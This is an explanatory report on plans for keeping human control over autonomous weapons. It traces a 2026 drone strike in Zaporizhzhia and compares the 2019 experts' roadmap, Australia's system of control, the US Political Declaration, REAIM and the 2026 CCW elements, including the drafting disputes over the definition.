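# Roadmaps for maintaining human control over autonomous military systems

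## What autonomous weapons are and why their control needs a plan

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without further action by a human operator. The US Navy has used one, the Phalanx, since 1980. It is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship. Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them, has been in service since the 1990s. For decades such weapons were built mostly for targets that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. Cheap cameras, small computers and image recognition have since widened the range of targets to vehicles, buildings and people, and both armies in the Russia-Ukraine war now test drones that pick their own targets.

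Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Lawyers, engineers, campaigners and defence ministries have also drawn up proposals. A control roadmap is a plan for keeping people in control of these weapons. It sets out which rules, technical measures and institutions to use and how to put them in place. One attack in the summer of 2026 raises most of the problems a roadmap has to address.

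### One attack from order to impact

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone, shaped like a model aeroplane, flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians near a gas station. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reconstructs the flight from the accounts of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. The drone worked as a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits or searches over an area and then crashes into its target, although it searched only during the last stretch of its flight. A person may make a decision at five points in an attack of this kind.

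Operators first set the drone's mission by programming it to fly to a particular gas station. Local air defence officials say that Russia has targeted pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres in its trials over the city. It is unclear why Russia chose gas stations.

Someone also had to define the target profile, the sensor pattern that a weapon treats as a target. Developers had trained the drone's software to recognise certain kinds of object, most likely propane tanks in this case. They had not encrypted the onboard computer, so Ukrainian investigators could find the list of these objects in the code. Whoever wrote that list chose what kinds of object the drone would attack, without knowing which one it would attack or who would be standing beside it.

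No one made any further decisions after the launch. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drone navigated by comparing the ground below with stored images of the terrain.

The remaining ways to control the drone were to watch it and to abort the attack, and neither was possible here. The drone carried a camera but no antenna, so the pictures went only to the onboard computer, an Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the gas station and exploded short of its target. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

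This account comes from the Ukrainian side, and the computers that reporters photographed came from two other drones. But the missing antennas, the radio silence and the recovered code all suggest that the drone was flying without a pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting software killing civilians. The immediate cause was bad steering, and a piloted drone can also hit a wall, but a pilot with a video feed might have seen people running and turned away.

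### The targeting cycle and the critical functions

Armed forces have long had a procedure for deciding what to attack. The US version, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), is a targeting cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives and guidance; staff develop and rank candidate targets; staff work out which weapons would suit each one; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the mission; and analysts assess the result. Targets known in advance go through the whole cycle. For targets that turn up during operations, units run a faster sequence within the fifth phase: find (detect a possible target), fix (locate and identify it), track, target (choose a weapon and get approval), engage and assess.

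Over Zaporizhzhia, people handled the early steps, then software identified, selected and engaged the target. These three tasks are called the critical functions, and the definition of autonomous weapons under discussion at the UN is based on them.

The split between human and machine target selection is less clear than it sounds. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that military doctrine treats selection as a gradual narrowing of a pool of candidates, with no single moment of choice. Here the operators narrowed the pool to one gas station and one class of object, and the software was to narrow it to one tank, so there is no good answer to whether a person or a machine selected the target. Sari would base the definition on the division of labour between operator and system, which seems right because investigators can establish that division from a mission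 file and a wreck.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses cruder terms. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only targets that the person has approved, "on the loop" if the weapon attacks by itself while the person watches and can step in, and "out of the loop" if nobody can step in after launch.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an "in the loop" attack at Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. Russian jamming had already stopped two piloted drones. A Ukrainian pilot and his navigator then studied the camera image from another drone and a digital map, agreed on a building, and flipped a switch that gave the drone's software control. The drone lost its radio link on the way down but still hit the building.

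A Swedish trial in January 2026 fits the "on the loop" description. The drone's software ranked several objects on a test range and bombed the top-ranked one, an armoured engineering vehicle. But Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) reports that the software relied on a map that people had drawn. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a pilot stood by with a live link throughout and never used it.

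The Zaporizhzhia case and an earlier Ukrainian test near Bakhmut are examples of "out of the loop" use. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) relays a New Scientist report that a manufacturer has confirmed that ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers.

These phrases are too coarse for writing rules. At Borysivka the soldiers were in the loop when they chose the building and out of it seconds later, so a rule would have to specify which moment counts. "Out of the loop" covers both the drone sent to one gas station and the ten quadcopters set to hit anything, although people had specified the target much more narrowly in the first case. A person can also be "in the loop" without being able to judge the strike well. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering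 munitions that at least 16 states had acquired. Makers advertise most such weapons as having an operator who monitors the flight, authorises each strike and can call it off. But Bode and Watts conclude that sensor-based targeting over longer times and distances may leave that control "more nominal than meaningful". They acknowledge that public sources reveal little about what operators actually do.

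The phrases miss some cases. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that the only autonomous component in an attack might be the software that identifies the target, with an ordinary fighter jet then carrying out the strike. The jet's pilot is plainly a human in the loop, but may have no way to check the software's identification.

### What the law requires of an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all weapons. Three of its rules matter most here.

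Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A gas station is normally a civilian object. It becomes a military objective only if it contributes to military action, for example by fuelling army trucks, and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A propane tank looks the same in both cases, so software trained to recognise propane tanks cannot determine whether the station is a military objective. In cases of doubt, NATO targeting doctrine presumes that a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action, but the United States has entered a reservation against that presumption.

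Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, attacking a fuel truck may be lawful when it is on an empty road at night but unlawful when it is in a queue of family cars.

Precautions in attack are the duties to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a school bus pulls up beside the targeted fuel truck, a crew that can see the bus and still control the weapon must reconsider the attack. A crew that launched a drone without an antenna can't do this, because it receives no information from the drone and can't call it back.

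There is disagreement about when verification must be finished. As Sari reads its position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) expects the operator to finish before launch. Sari argues that the duty applies to the actual object under attack, so it continues until the weapon has selected a specific object. The proportionality assessment must then wait too, because nobody can weigh the harm around a target before knowing which target it is. Under the ICRC's position, an operator who cannot complete verification beforehand may not launch, whereas under Sari's, a supervisor or the weapon itself would have to do some of the checking during the flight.

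### Why armed forces want autonomy and why others want limits

The oldest reason for letting weapons engage targets on their own is speed. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) found that most weapons with this ability at the time were defensive, and that militaries intended them to fire on their own only when people would be too slow to react.

In Ukraine, the pressing reason for autonomy is jamming. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a drone pilot said that a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank would have been impossible without AI guidance. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes a module that flies the final approach once a pilot has marked a target. By the summer of 2025 it could do this from up to 2,000 metres away, and by the end of that year, according to The New York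 Times, the company had delivered more than 50,000 modules to frontline units. Autonomy also reduces the need for pilots, who have become prime targets, and a force that does not need one for every drone can launch more drones.

Some experts also told Kramer that armies should one day be required to put AI into weapons on humanitarian grounds, because an artillery shell falls without any check on what lies beneath it. That may prove right for good software in simple surroundings, but it is hard to reconcile with current equipment. Ukrainian technicians who work with these drones described them to The New York Times as brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

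In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues argue that the core problem with autonomous weapons is that the user does not know the specific target, or the time or place of the strike, because the environment triggers the weapon. This makes unintended, unlawful attacks more likely.

It is also harder to decide which people are responsible. The UK government holds that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and few would disagree. But the planner who picked the gas station, the developers who trained the software and the crew that launched the drone can each blame the others, and none of them decided that it should explode where it did.

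Critics also fear escalation, because two forces whose weapons react to each other within seconds could widen a fight before commanders on either side understood the first shot. McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

The objection from human dignity would apply even if the machines never made mistakes. Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots campaign told The New York Times that the capacity to select targets autonomously is "a moral line that should not be crossed". This objection is much stronger against weapons that target people than against guns that shoot at missiles.

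### Why one rule is not a plan

"Keep a human in the loop" is the obvious response and a reasonable aim, but Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) explain that it fails as a rule because any single formula for every weapon and every use is either too permissive or too restrictive. Their example of a permissive formula is a Dutch approach under which commanders exercise control when they plan the attack. The Zaporizhzhia strike could pass that test, since people planned it. If the rule instead required a person to approve each shot, it would forbid a Phalanx from firing by itself at a missile seconds from the ship, a restriction hardly anyone wants.

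Governments do not agree on what "human control" means. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the US delegation objected that states interpret this and related terms, such as the campaigners' "meaningful human control", differently, and it asked for specific measures instead. The United States has its own reasons for resisting the term, but its observation is accurate.

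Boulanin and colleagues sort measures for human control into three kinds: limits on the weapon (its targets, area and running time), control of the surroundings (keeping civilians out, for instance), and supervision by a person who can intervene. They recommend combining them. Having a human in the loop provides only supervision, and jamming can cut the link it depends on in mid-flight. A force that expects to lose the link can still restrict where the weapon flies and for how long, but it must set those limits before launch.

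A control roadmap therefore has eight matters to settle, and the Zaporizhzhia drone raises every one of them.

1. Scope: which systems the rules cover, and whether they reach a drone that flies to a fixed address and picks its target only at the end.
2. Standard of control: how much a person must know and be able to influence before an attack counts as that person's decision.
3. Mission limits: which targets, what area, how long and how many attacks one launch may involve. A gas station in a city might fail here at once.
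4. Checks before use: who tests the software and reviews its legality, and against what. Trials over an inhabited city are a poor substitute for a test range.
5. Operators: what training, information and time people need in order to judge what the machine proposes.
6. Intervention: who watches a weapon after launch, how they can stop it, and what it does when the link fails or was never there.
7. Records and verification: what data the weapon and its unit must keep, and who may inspect them. Investigators could read the Zaporizhzhia code only because nobody had encrypted it.
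8. Adoption: how to get armed forces, suppliers and states to accept the rules. The CCW's expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument on 4 September 2026, but a set of elements binds no one, and the computer in the drone was a consumer product that anyone can buy from a reseller.

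## Existing roadmaps and frameworks

In 2007 the Pentagon began publishing long-range plans for robotic aircraft, vehicles and boats, which it later called *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmaps*. The 2017–2042 edition has four themes: making machines from different manufacturers work together, giving them more autonomy, securing their networks, and pairing them with soldiers. The roadmaps are capability plans that show industry what the armed forces hope to buy. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in a separate policy, Directive 3000.09.

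A capability plan can give people who write rules years of warning, but its planners mostly treat human attention as something to save wherever operators are scarce or slow. A control roadmap starts from who must be able to decide on an attack and who must be able to stop it. Nobody has yet written a complete control roadmap. The nearest attempts are a plan by seven researchers, a description of one country's procedures, two sets of political pledges and a UN text.

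### The experts' roadmap of 2019

Seven people finished the paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems: A Roadmapping Exercise* in September 2019. Six were university researchers in robotics or AI: Ronald Arkin, Leslie Kaelbling, Stuart Russell, Dorsa Sadigh, Bart Selman and Toby Walsh. The seventh, Paul Scharre, was a think-tank analyst who had led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09. That October, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a version for general readers, *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*.

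The group disagreed about whether to ban autonomous weapons. Russell and Walsh had campaigned for a ban. Arkin had argued for years that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do, in which case a permanent ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Scharre doubted that a broad ban would hold. In their introduction, they warn of legal, moral and strategic dangers but also grant that AI could reduce harm to non-combatants. The group then looked for measures that people on each side could support for their own reasons, and proposed five.

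The boldest proposal, which states never took up, was a renewable five-year moratorium on developing, deploying, transferring or using autonomous weapons that kill people. It would give states time to study the risks and reduce the pressure to field such weapons before they were reliable. The group excluded weapons aimed at vehicles or equipment, human-supervised fixed defences of occupied bases, and weapons that hunt a specific individual whom a person has already chosen, within a limited time and area. These exceptions probably made agreement possible, but they left a large gap. The moratorium would have covered the Bakhmut quadcopters, which were set to hit anything, but not the Zaporizhzhia drone, which was most likely looking for propane tanks.

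The group also listed ways to check compliance with a moratorium. States could declare their inventories. Drone makers could report suspicious bulk orders, as chemical companies do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Engineers could build weapons that require the operator to log in and that keep records nobody can alter. Alternatively, they could connect the firing circuit to the remote operator and keep it physically separate from the onboard computer. Few later documents are nearly as detailed about the technology.

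A set of principles for human involvement in the use of force has fared much better. They require whoever starts an attack to understand the weapon, the targets, the surroundings and the context well enough to judge whether that particular attack is lawful. The attack must also be limited in space, time, type of target and means, so that there is something definite to judge. In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles of their own, including that people remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. The limits on attacks took longer to be adopted, but the UN draft of December 2025 contains nearly the same list. It is hard to tell whether the seven researchers influenced the draft, since the ICRC and many governments were pushing the same idea.

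To prevent accidental escalation, the group also proposed that autonomous weapons near an opponent's forces should not fire first without explicit human authorisation, and that armed forces should build robust radio links to recall their weapons. It asked armies not to jam an opponent's ability to recall its own weapons, which looks unrealistic after the jamming in Ukraine. The UN drafts concern the legality of attacks and contain no measures against escalation, which can happen by accident even when every shot is lawful.

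The group wanted to keep such weapons from criminals, terrorists and rogue states. It proposed controls on large sales of robots that could be armed, along with geofencing (software that keeps a drone out of certain areas), hard-wired kill switches and control chips that nobody can reprogram. But the computer in the Russian drones is a reprogrammable consumer product, and drafters dropped the main UN provision on transferring unlawful autonomous weapons in the final week.

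The roadmap's last proposal was for research on making these weapons reliable, assessing their strategic risks, and keeping the people who use them morally engaged. Such work continues. During the UN expert group's final session, for example, the UN's disarmament research institute ran four workshops in which delegates applied IHL to realistic scenarios, according to the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. But the roadmap did not specify who would pay for the research or how to judge when enough was known to end a moratorium.

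### Australia's system of control

Also in 2019, Australia gave the UN expert group a working paper titled *Australia's System of Control and applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Australia argued that a modern military already controls every weapon through layers of law, procedure and training, and that it can apply the same layers to autonomous weapons.

If the Australian forces wanted a new loitering munition, lawyers and policy staff would set the legal framework, and designers would work within it. Engineers would test the weapon, and lawyers would review whether it could be used lawfully. The forces would then accept it into service, and train and certify its operators. Before an operation, commanders would choose the weapon for the task and set limits on its use through rules of engagement and targeting orders. After an attack, staff would evaluate it, and their findings would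 go back into training and design.

The paper usefully addresses decisions made months before an attack, when many of the choices that determine who gets hurt are made. Much of the public debate concerns only the last few seconds. An existing organisation can also carry out the plan, because it already has the lawyers, test ranges and commanders.

The model's weakness is that it sets no threshold for control. A weapon counts as under control if it has passed through the layers, which are run by the same state that built it. The model does not specify how much the operator must know about the target, and it does not rule out a weapon that nobody can recall. A careful force would do well under this approach, but outsiders could not distinguish it from a careless force that had copied the same organisation chart.

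### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

In February 2023 the United States presented a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, and that November it issued a revised text with the first group of endorsing states. By the end of 2024 nearly 60 states had joined, mostly US allies and partners, but not Russia or China.

The declaration covers all military AI, from logistics software to weapons. Its endorsers agree to ten measures, including legal reviews, senior officials' oversight of high-consequence uses, training against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It does not ban any kind of weapon or require a person to approve an attack. The revised version dropped the first version's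 commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Most of the declaration's measures are sensible and would have helped in places like Zaporizhzhia if Russia had signed in good faith. But nearly every measure depends on an adjective such as "appropriate" or "rigorous", which each endorsing state defines for itself. The declaration's main practical value may be the regular meetings among its endorsers, where officials can compare how they test and review these systems.

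The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a general call to action. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*, whose principles cover legality, human responsibility, safeguards against malfunction, and human involvement in the use of force. China attended but did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document. China again did not sign, and neither did the United States, which had endorsed the *Blueprint*. A Global Commission that grew out of the first summit published a report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025, with advice on building responsibility into military AI from the design stage.

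These efforts and the UN talks have run in parallel for years, with mostly the same diplomats. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warned that states may be missing a chance to align the two. For example, software that ranks targets for a human pilot falls under the broad pledges on military AI but may fall outside the UN definition of an autonomous weapon, so an army could be working under different standards for two parts of the same attack.

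### How the UN elements came about

The most important text of the last few years is the set of elements that the CCW's expert group adopted on 4 September 2026. States created the group in 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts, and for years it discussed principles but drafted little. In 2023 the CCW's parties told it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words let states that wanted a treaty work on the same draft as states that wanted nothing binding.

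The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced that draft at the group's second session of 2024. He called it a rolling text because he meant to revise it after each round of talks. The first version combined states' proposals with the group's earlier conclusions. The group met formally for 30 days from 2024 to 2026, mostly after he had introduced the text, and he held many informal consultations between those meetings. He described the process a week after adoption, at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference (automatic transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

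The text changed often. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists full or partial versions from November 2024, March 2025 (two versions) and May 2025. The opening section, which defines the weapons, caused the most trouble. In *Make It or Break It*, Varella (2025) describes a September 2025 session at which delegates debated the chair's revised definition on Thursday and new wording from the ICRC on Friday.

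At the same session, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to start negotiating from the text as it stood, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The chair issued another full version in December and explained the changes to observers in an online meeting in January 2026. The mood at that meeting was cautiously optimistic, though concerns remained, according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026).

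According to a United Nations transcript, the chair was considering in March 2026 whether to put the elements in the final report's conclusions or in an annex, where the 2019 guiding principles had gone. He also expected to make no recommendations. The final report includes the elements in its conclusions and makes two recommendations.

The last week began on 31 August. The chair circulated a revised draft on Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left. Most of the delegates who spoke could accept it, and several warned against cutting any more. Norway's delegate called it "a razor-thin landing zone" and said that agreement would be hard to reach if anyone weakened the text further, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). On Friday the chair proposed to stop the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past midnight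 and still end on its official date. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says the meeting actually ended in the early hours of Saturday.

### What the elements contain and what the drafters removed

The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is the best place to see the full design. It opens with a warning that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. Five parts follow:

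- Part I defines a lethal autonomous weapon system, the UN's term for an autonomous weapon, by its ability to carry out the three critical functions without human intervention.
- Part II restates that IHL applies in full, and that it places duties on states and people and none on machines.
- Part III prohibits weapons that nobody can use lawfully and any use whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. All other uses need "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with a list of measures for achieving it.
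- Part IV covers the life of the weapon: legal reviews, testing, training, and steps against bias in the data and in the operator.
- Part V deals with responsibility, including instructions for personnel and the investigation of incidents.

Part III takes what diplomats call a two-tier approach, prohibiting some systems and regulating the rest. The prohibitions add little, because IHL already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians. The draft's list of measures goes beyond restating the law, but it begins with "should", so the measures are worded as recommendations. They include limits on types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements, a way to deactivate the weapon in time or have it disable itself, and a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.

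The adopted report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) keeps this general plan. The summary by In den Bosch covers a definition, the application of IHL with its prohibitions, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility. In the numbering used a few hours before adoption, the definition was in paragraph 25, measures for control in paragraph 36, legal reviews in paragraph 37 and the recommendations in paragraph 46.

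The adopted definition differs from the December text in several places. It refers to weapons and other components "operating together" rather than a "functionally integrated" combination of them, and the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The chair told delegates that "operating together" meant the same as "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) disputes this and rates the formula a mixed success.

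A less conspicuous change concerns knowledge of the weapon. The December text required states to ensure, through testing and training, that its capabilities, limitations and likely effects "are understood". United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the chair's explanation on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new draft required only that these things can be understood. That reasoning is fair, since no ministry can guarantee that an operator understands a weapon, but the new wording still changes what states must do. A state could comply by producing a good manual, even if nobody read it, and any requirement to read it would have to come from other provisions.

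The largest cut was a paragraph in the December text under which states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. They could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy those afterwards. In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September, explaining that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. He suggested that future negotiators return to it. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines objected or expressed regret, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk of such weapons ending up in the wrong hands.

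Human Rights Watch says the text also dropped references to design and development and the mention of ethical considerations, and narrowed from international law as a whole to IHL alone. The chair's summary uses a slightly wider phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", so the cut may be smaller than campaigners fear, but the text seems to no longer cover human rights law outside armed conflict.

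Some of this happened late, as the history of four technical terms shows. "Predictable", "reliable", "explainable" and "traceable" do not appear in the December text. Supporters got them into a later draft, over the objection that they were not agreed terms in IHL. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation sensibly said that the terms have separate technical meanings and that the important thing is for a system to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. On 3 September Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three terms, while Peru praised the draft for keeping those three. All four were removed before the text was adopted.

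Austria told the preparatory meeting a week later that a few delegations had introduced changes "at last minute", some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on cuts, but still considers the adopted text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Austria called it a solid basis. These assessments seem right, because the group had never before agreed on a definition or on such a long list of measures, and negotiators can restore a deleted paragraph more easily than draft a new one.

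None of the group's work is binding, and France reminded delegates that the group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. On the last day, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations, that each "must" reflects only duties a state already has, and that human control need not mean constant direct control at every phase. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important and that each state should decide on its forms and methods. Under that approach, Russia would decide for itself what human control the Zaporizhzhia drone required.

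The report recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. In November 2026, states gave experts two years to draw up rules and left open whether the rules will be binding, The Science Diplomat reported.

### How the frameworks compare

In the table, "specified" means a text has enough detail for an outsider to check whether a military force complies with it. "Partly" means the text addresses the matter but leaves most of the substance to each state. The last column rates the December 2025 rolling text. The adopted elements follow the same plan in weaker wording, so the ratings are, if anything, too high for them.

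| Matter | 2019 experts' roadmap | Australia's system of control | Political Declaration | REAIM Blueprint (2024) | UN rolling text (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Specified | Partly | Partly | Partly | Specified |
| Standard of control | Specified | Partly | Missing | Partly | Partly |
| Mission limits | Partly | Partly | Partly | Missing | Partly |
| Checks before use | Partly | Specified | Partly | Partly | Partly |
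| Operators | Partly | Specified | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Intervention | Partly | Partly | Partly | Missing | Partly |
| Records and verification | Specified | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Adoption | Partly | Missing | Partly | Partly | Missing |

Some of these ratings are debatable. The 2019 roadmap is rated "specified" for verification because its measures are concrete, although the group offered them as options. The "missing" rating for adoption in Australia's paper is a little strict, because the paper describes what one country already does.

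Seven people who answered to no government wrote the most precise plan, and the texts that many states support are the vaguest. The clearest gaps are in mission limits and intervention. Several frameworks have provisions for limiting an attack or switching a weapon off, but none has a figure for how long a weapon may search, how large an area it may cover, or how quickly someone must be able to stop it. No single number would suit every weapon, but frameworks could set numbers for particular classes of weapon and surroundings, and without them an inspector would have little to measure.

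## Which systems the rules cover

The measures in the 2026 elements apply only to weapons that fit the description in paragraph 25. A weapon that fits the description may still be lawful, and international humanitarian law binds anyone who uses a weapon that doesn't. Pakistan's delegate stressed that the paragraph sets the scope of the work and prohibits nothing by itself, according to a United Nations transcript. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the paragraph a working characterisation, and one of its subparagraphs allows states to add or remove types of weapon later.

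Paragraph 25 covers any combination of components that includes at least one weapon, if the components are "operating together" and the combination is "capable of" performing all three critical functions. The combination must be able to attack "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called a slightly earlier version workable and urged states not to narrow it. Several states tried to narrow it in the last week, and most of the argument was about particular weapons they wanted to include or exclude.

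### Capability, loss of life and intervention

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said before the group adopted the report that he understood "capable of" to apply to everything after it, including how the system engages its target. On this reading, a weapon's intended purpose and primary function do not matter.

China had wanted to limit the paragraph to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", citing a device that marks or lights up targets and might kill someone by accident. The chair replied that armies often use weapons for something other than their original purpose, as with the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved excellent against tanks. He was right to resist, because a manufacturer can claim any purpose for a weapon, but testers can find out what it is able to do.

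The phrase about loss of life was a compromise. Russia first asked for "causing death to a person", and the United States, India and South Korea supported "with lethal force". Panama asked whether the rules would cover a weapon that took a civilian's limb but did not kill him. Pakistan pointed out that under a test based on results, nobody could classify a weapon until it had fired. On the chair's reading, the adopted phrase also describes a capability, although it sounds like a test based on results. Under a subparagraph, a system still fits the description when a particular use only injures people or damages objects. A drone trained to hit propane tanks therefore qualifies because its warhead can kill, while a jammer that can only cut radio links presumably does not.

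A crew that watches a weapon and can stop it has not intervened until someone presses the stop button. The paragraph therefore covers supervised weapons that can complete an attack while the crew does nothing.

### Components "operating together"

The November 2024 draft used the term "integrated combination" of weapons and components (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Later drafts used "functionally integrated". On 31 August 2026 the US delegation said this term did not work for it, and the chair replaced it that afternoon. Britain welcomed the change because the old term had no agreed meaning. Brazil accepted it because the new wording still covered a weapon whose parts are in different places, such as a launcher on one truck and its targeting computer on another.

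Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk! in October 2026, argues that the change may have widened the definition considerably. He reads "functionally integrated" as limiting the weapon to components it needed to work, a limit that "operating together" does not contain. For example, a missile battery may receive data from a military weather station but can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the earlier wording.

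This matters most for networks. One sensor may detect a vehicle, a second may confirm what it is, a program elsewhere may process the data, and whichever launcher is in range may fire. The next attack may use different sensors and a different launcher, so nobody can say in advance which equipment makes up the autonomous weapon. Sari adds that the word "capable" stretches the definition further, since a sensor might count merely because it could contribute to an attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires states that have joined it to review the legality of new weapons. Those states might now also have to review radars and analysis software that are not weapons. Sari doubts it is clear whether states intended this, though he does not call it a flaw.

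The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. According to the United Nations transcript, he wanted simpler words because delegations might understand the old term differently and it sounded different in other languages.

Sari seems right about networks but less convincing about single components. Paragraph 25 requires the combination to be capable of all three critical functions, so a radar on its own does not qualify. But if the radar feeds a launcher with no person in between, the two are clearly operating together. Covering the pair is sensible, because otherwise an army could avoid the rules by moving its recognition software to another vehicle. However, it leaves lawyers unsure how much of a network to review. Negotiators could reduce this uncertainty by counting only components that help to identify, select or engage the target, which would exclude the weather station.

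### Who chose the target

Every autonomous weapon attacks what people have set it to look for, so the definition has to distinguish general instructions from a decision about a particular target. Under subparagraph (a), a weapon is covered if people have determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets".

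The word "group" nearly made the definition too narrow. The ICRC warned that it could mean a whole class, such as tanks in general. Pakistan said that a munition sent over a wide area to hunt for a category of objects was exactly what had worried the experts, and that this reading would exclude it from the definition. Both wanted to move or remove a word so that people would have to choose each target individually. The chair kept his wording but explained on the last day that a specific group is one the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation of vehicles. If they specify only a class and the weapon selects which members to attack, the definition still covers the weapon.

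That deals with the tank example, although the explanation is an oral statement and a later delegation may dispute it.

The timing of a strike is a harder problem. Brazil understood the exclusion as a way to leave out existing fire-and-forget missiles, which reach their targets soon after launch. It feared that the wording would also leave out a loitering munition whose target is already set but which searches for it for hours or days, while civilians move into the area. Brazil proposed requiring that people also determine the time and circumstances of the strike. The chair proposed the wording "the moment of engagement". Singapore, India and others objected that no one who launches a torpedo or a cruise missile knows exactly when it will hit. Britain suggested "circumstances" and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". The understandings that the chair read out before adoption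 deal only with who determined the target.

India and Singapore argued that time belongs in the later paragraph on limits to duration and area. But that paragraph applies only to weapons inside the definition, so it cannot restrict a munition that the exclusion has already removed from the definition.

### The American definitions

US policy divides weapons differently. Directive 3000.09, as quoted in Sari's working paper on target selection, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

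The definitions in the American directive and the UN text both depend on who selected the target, and both include weapons that people only supervise. But the American definition does not require that the weapon be able to kill. The directive also names a category of weapons that the UN text leaves out, and defines it by intention. A weapon intended to hit only the chosen target may still be able to hit something else.

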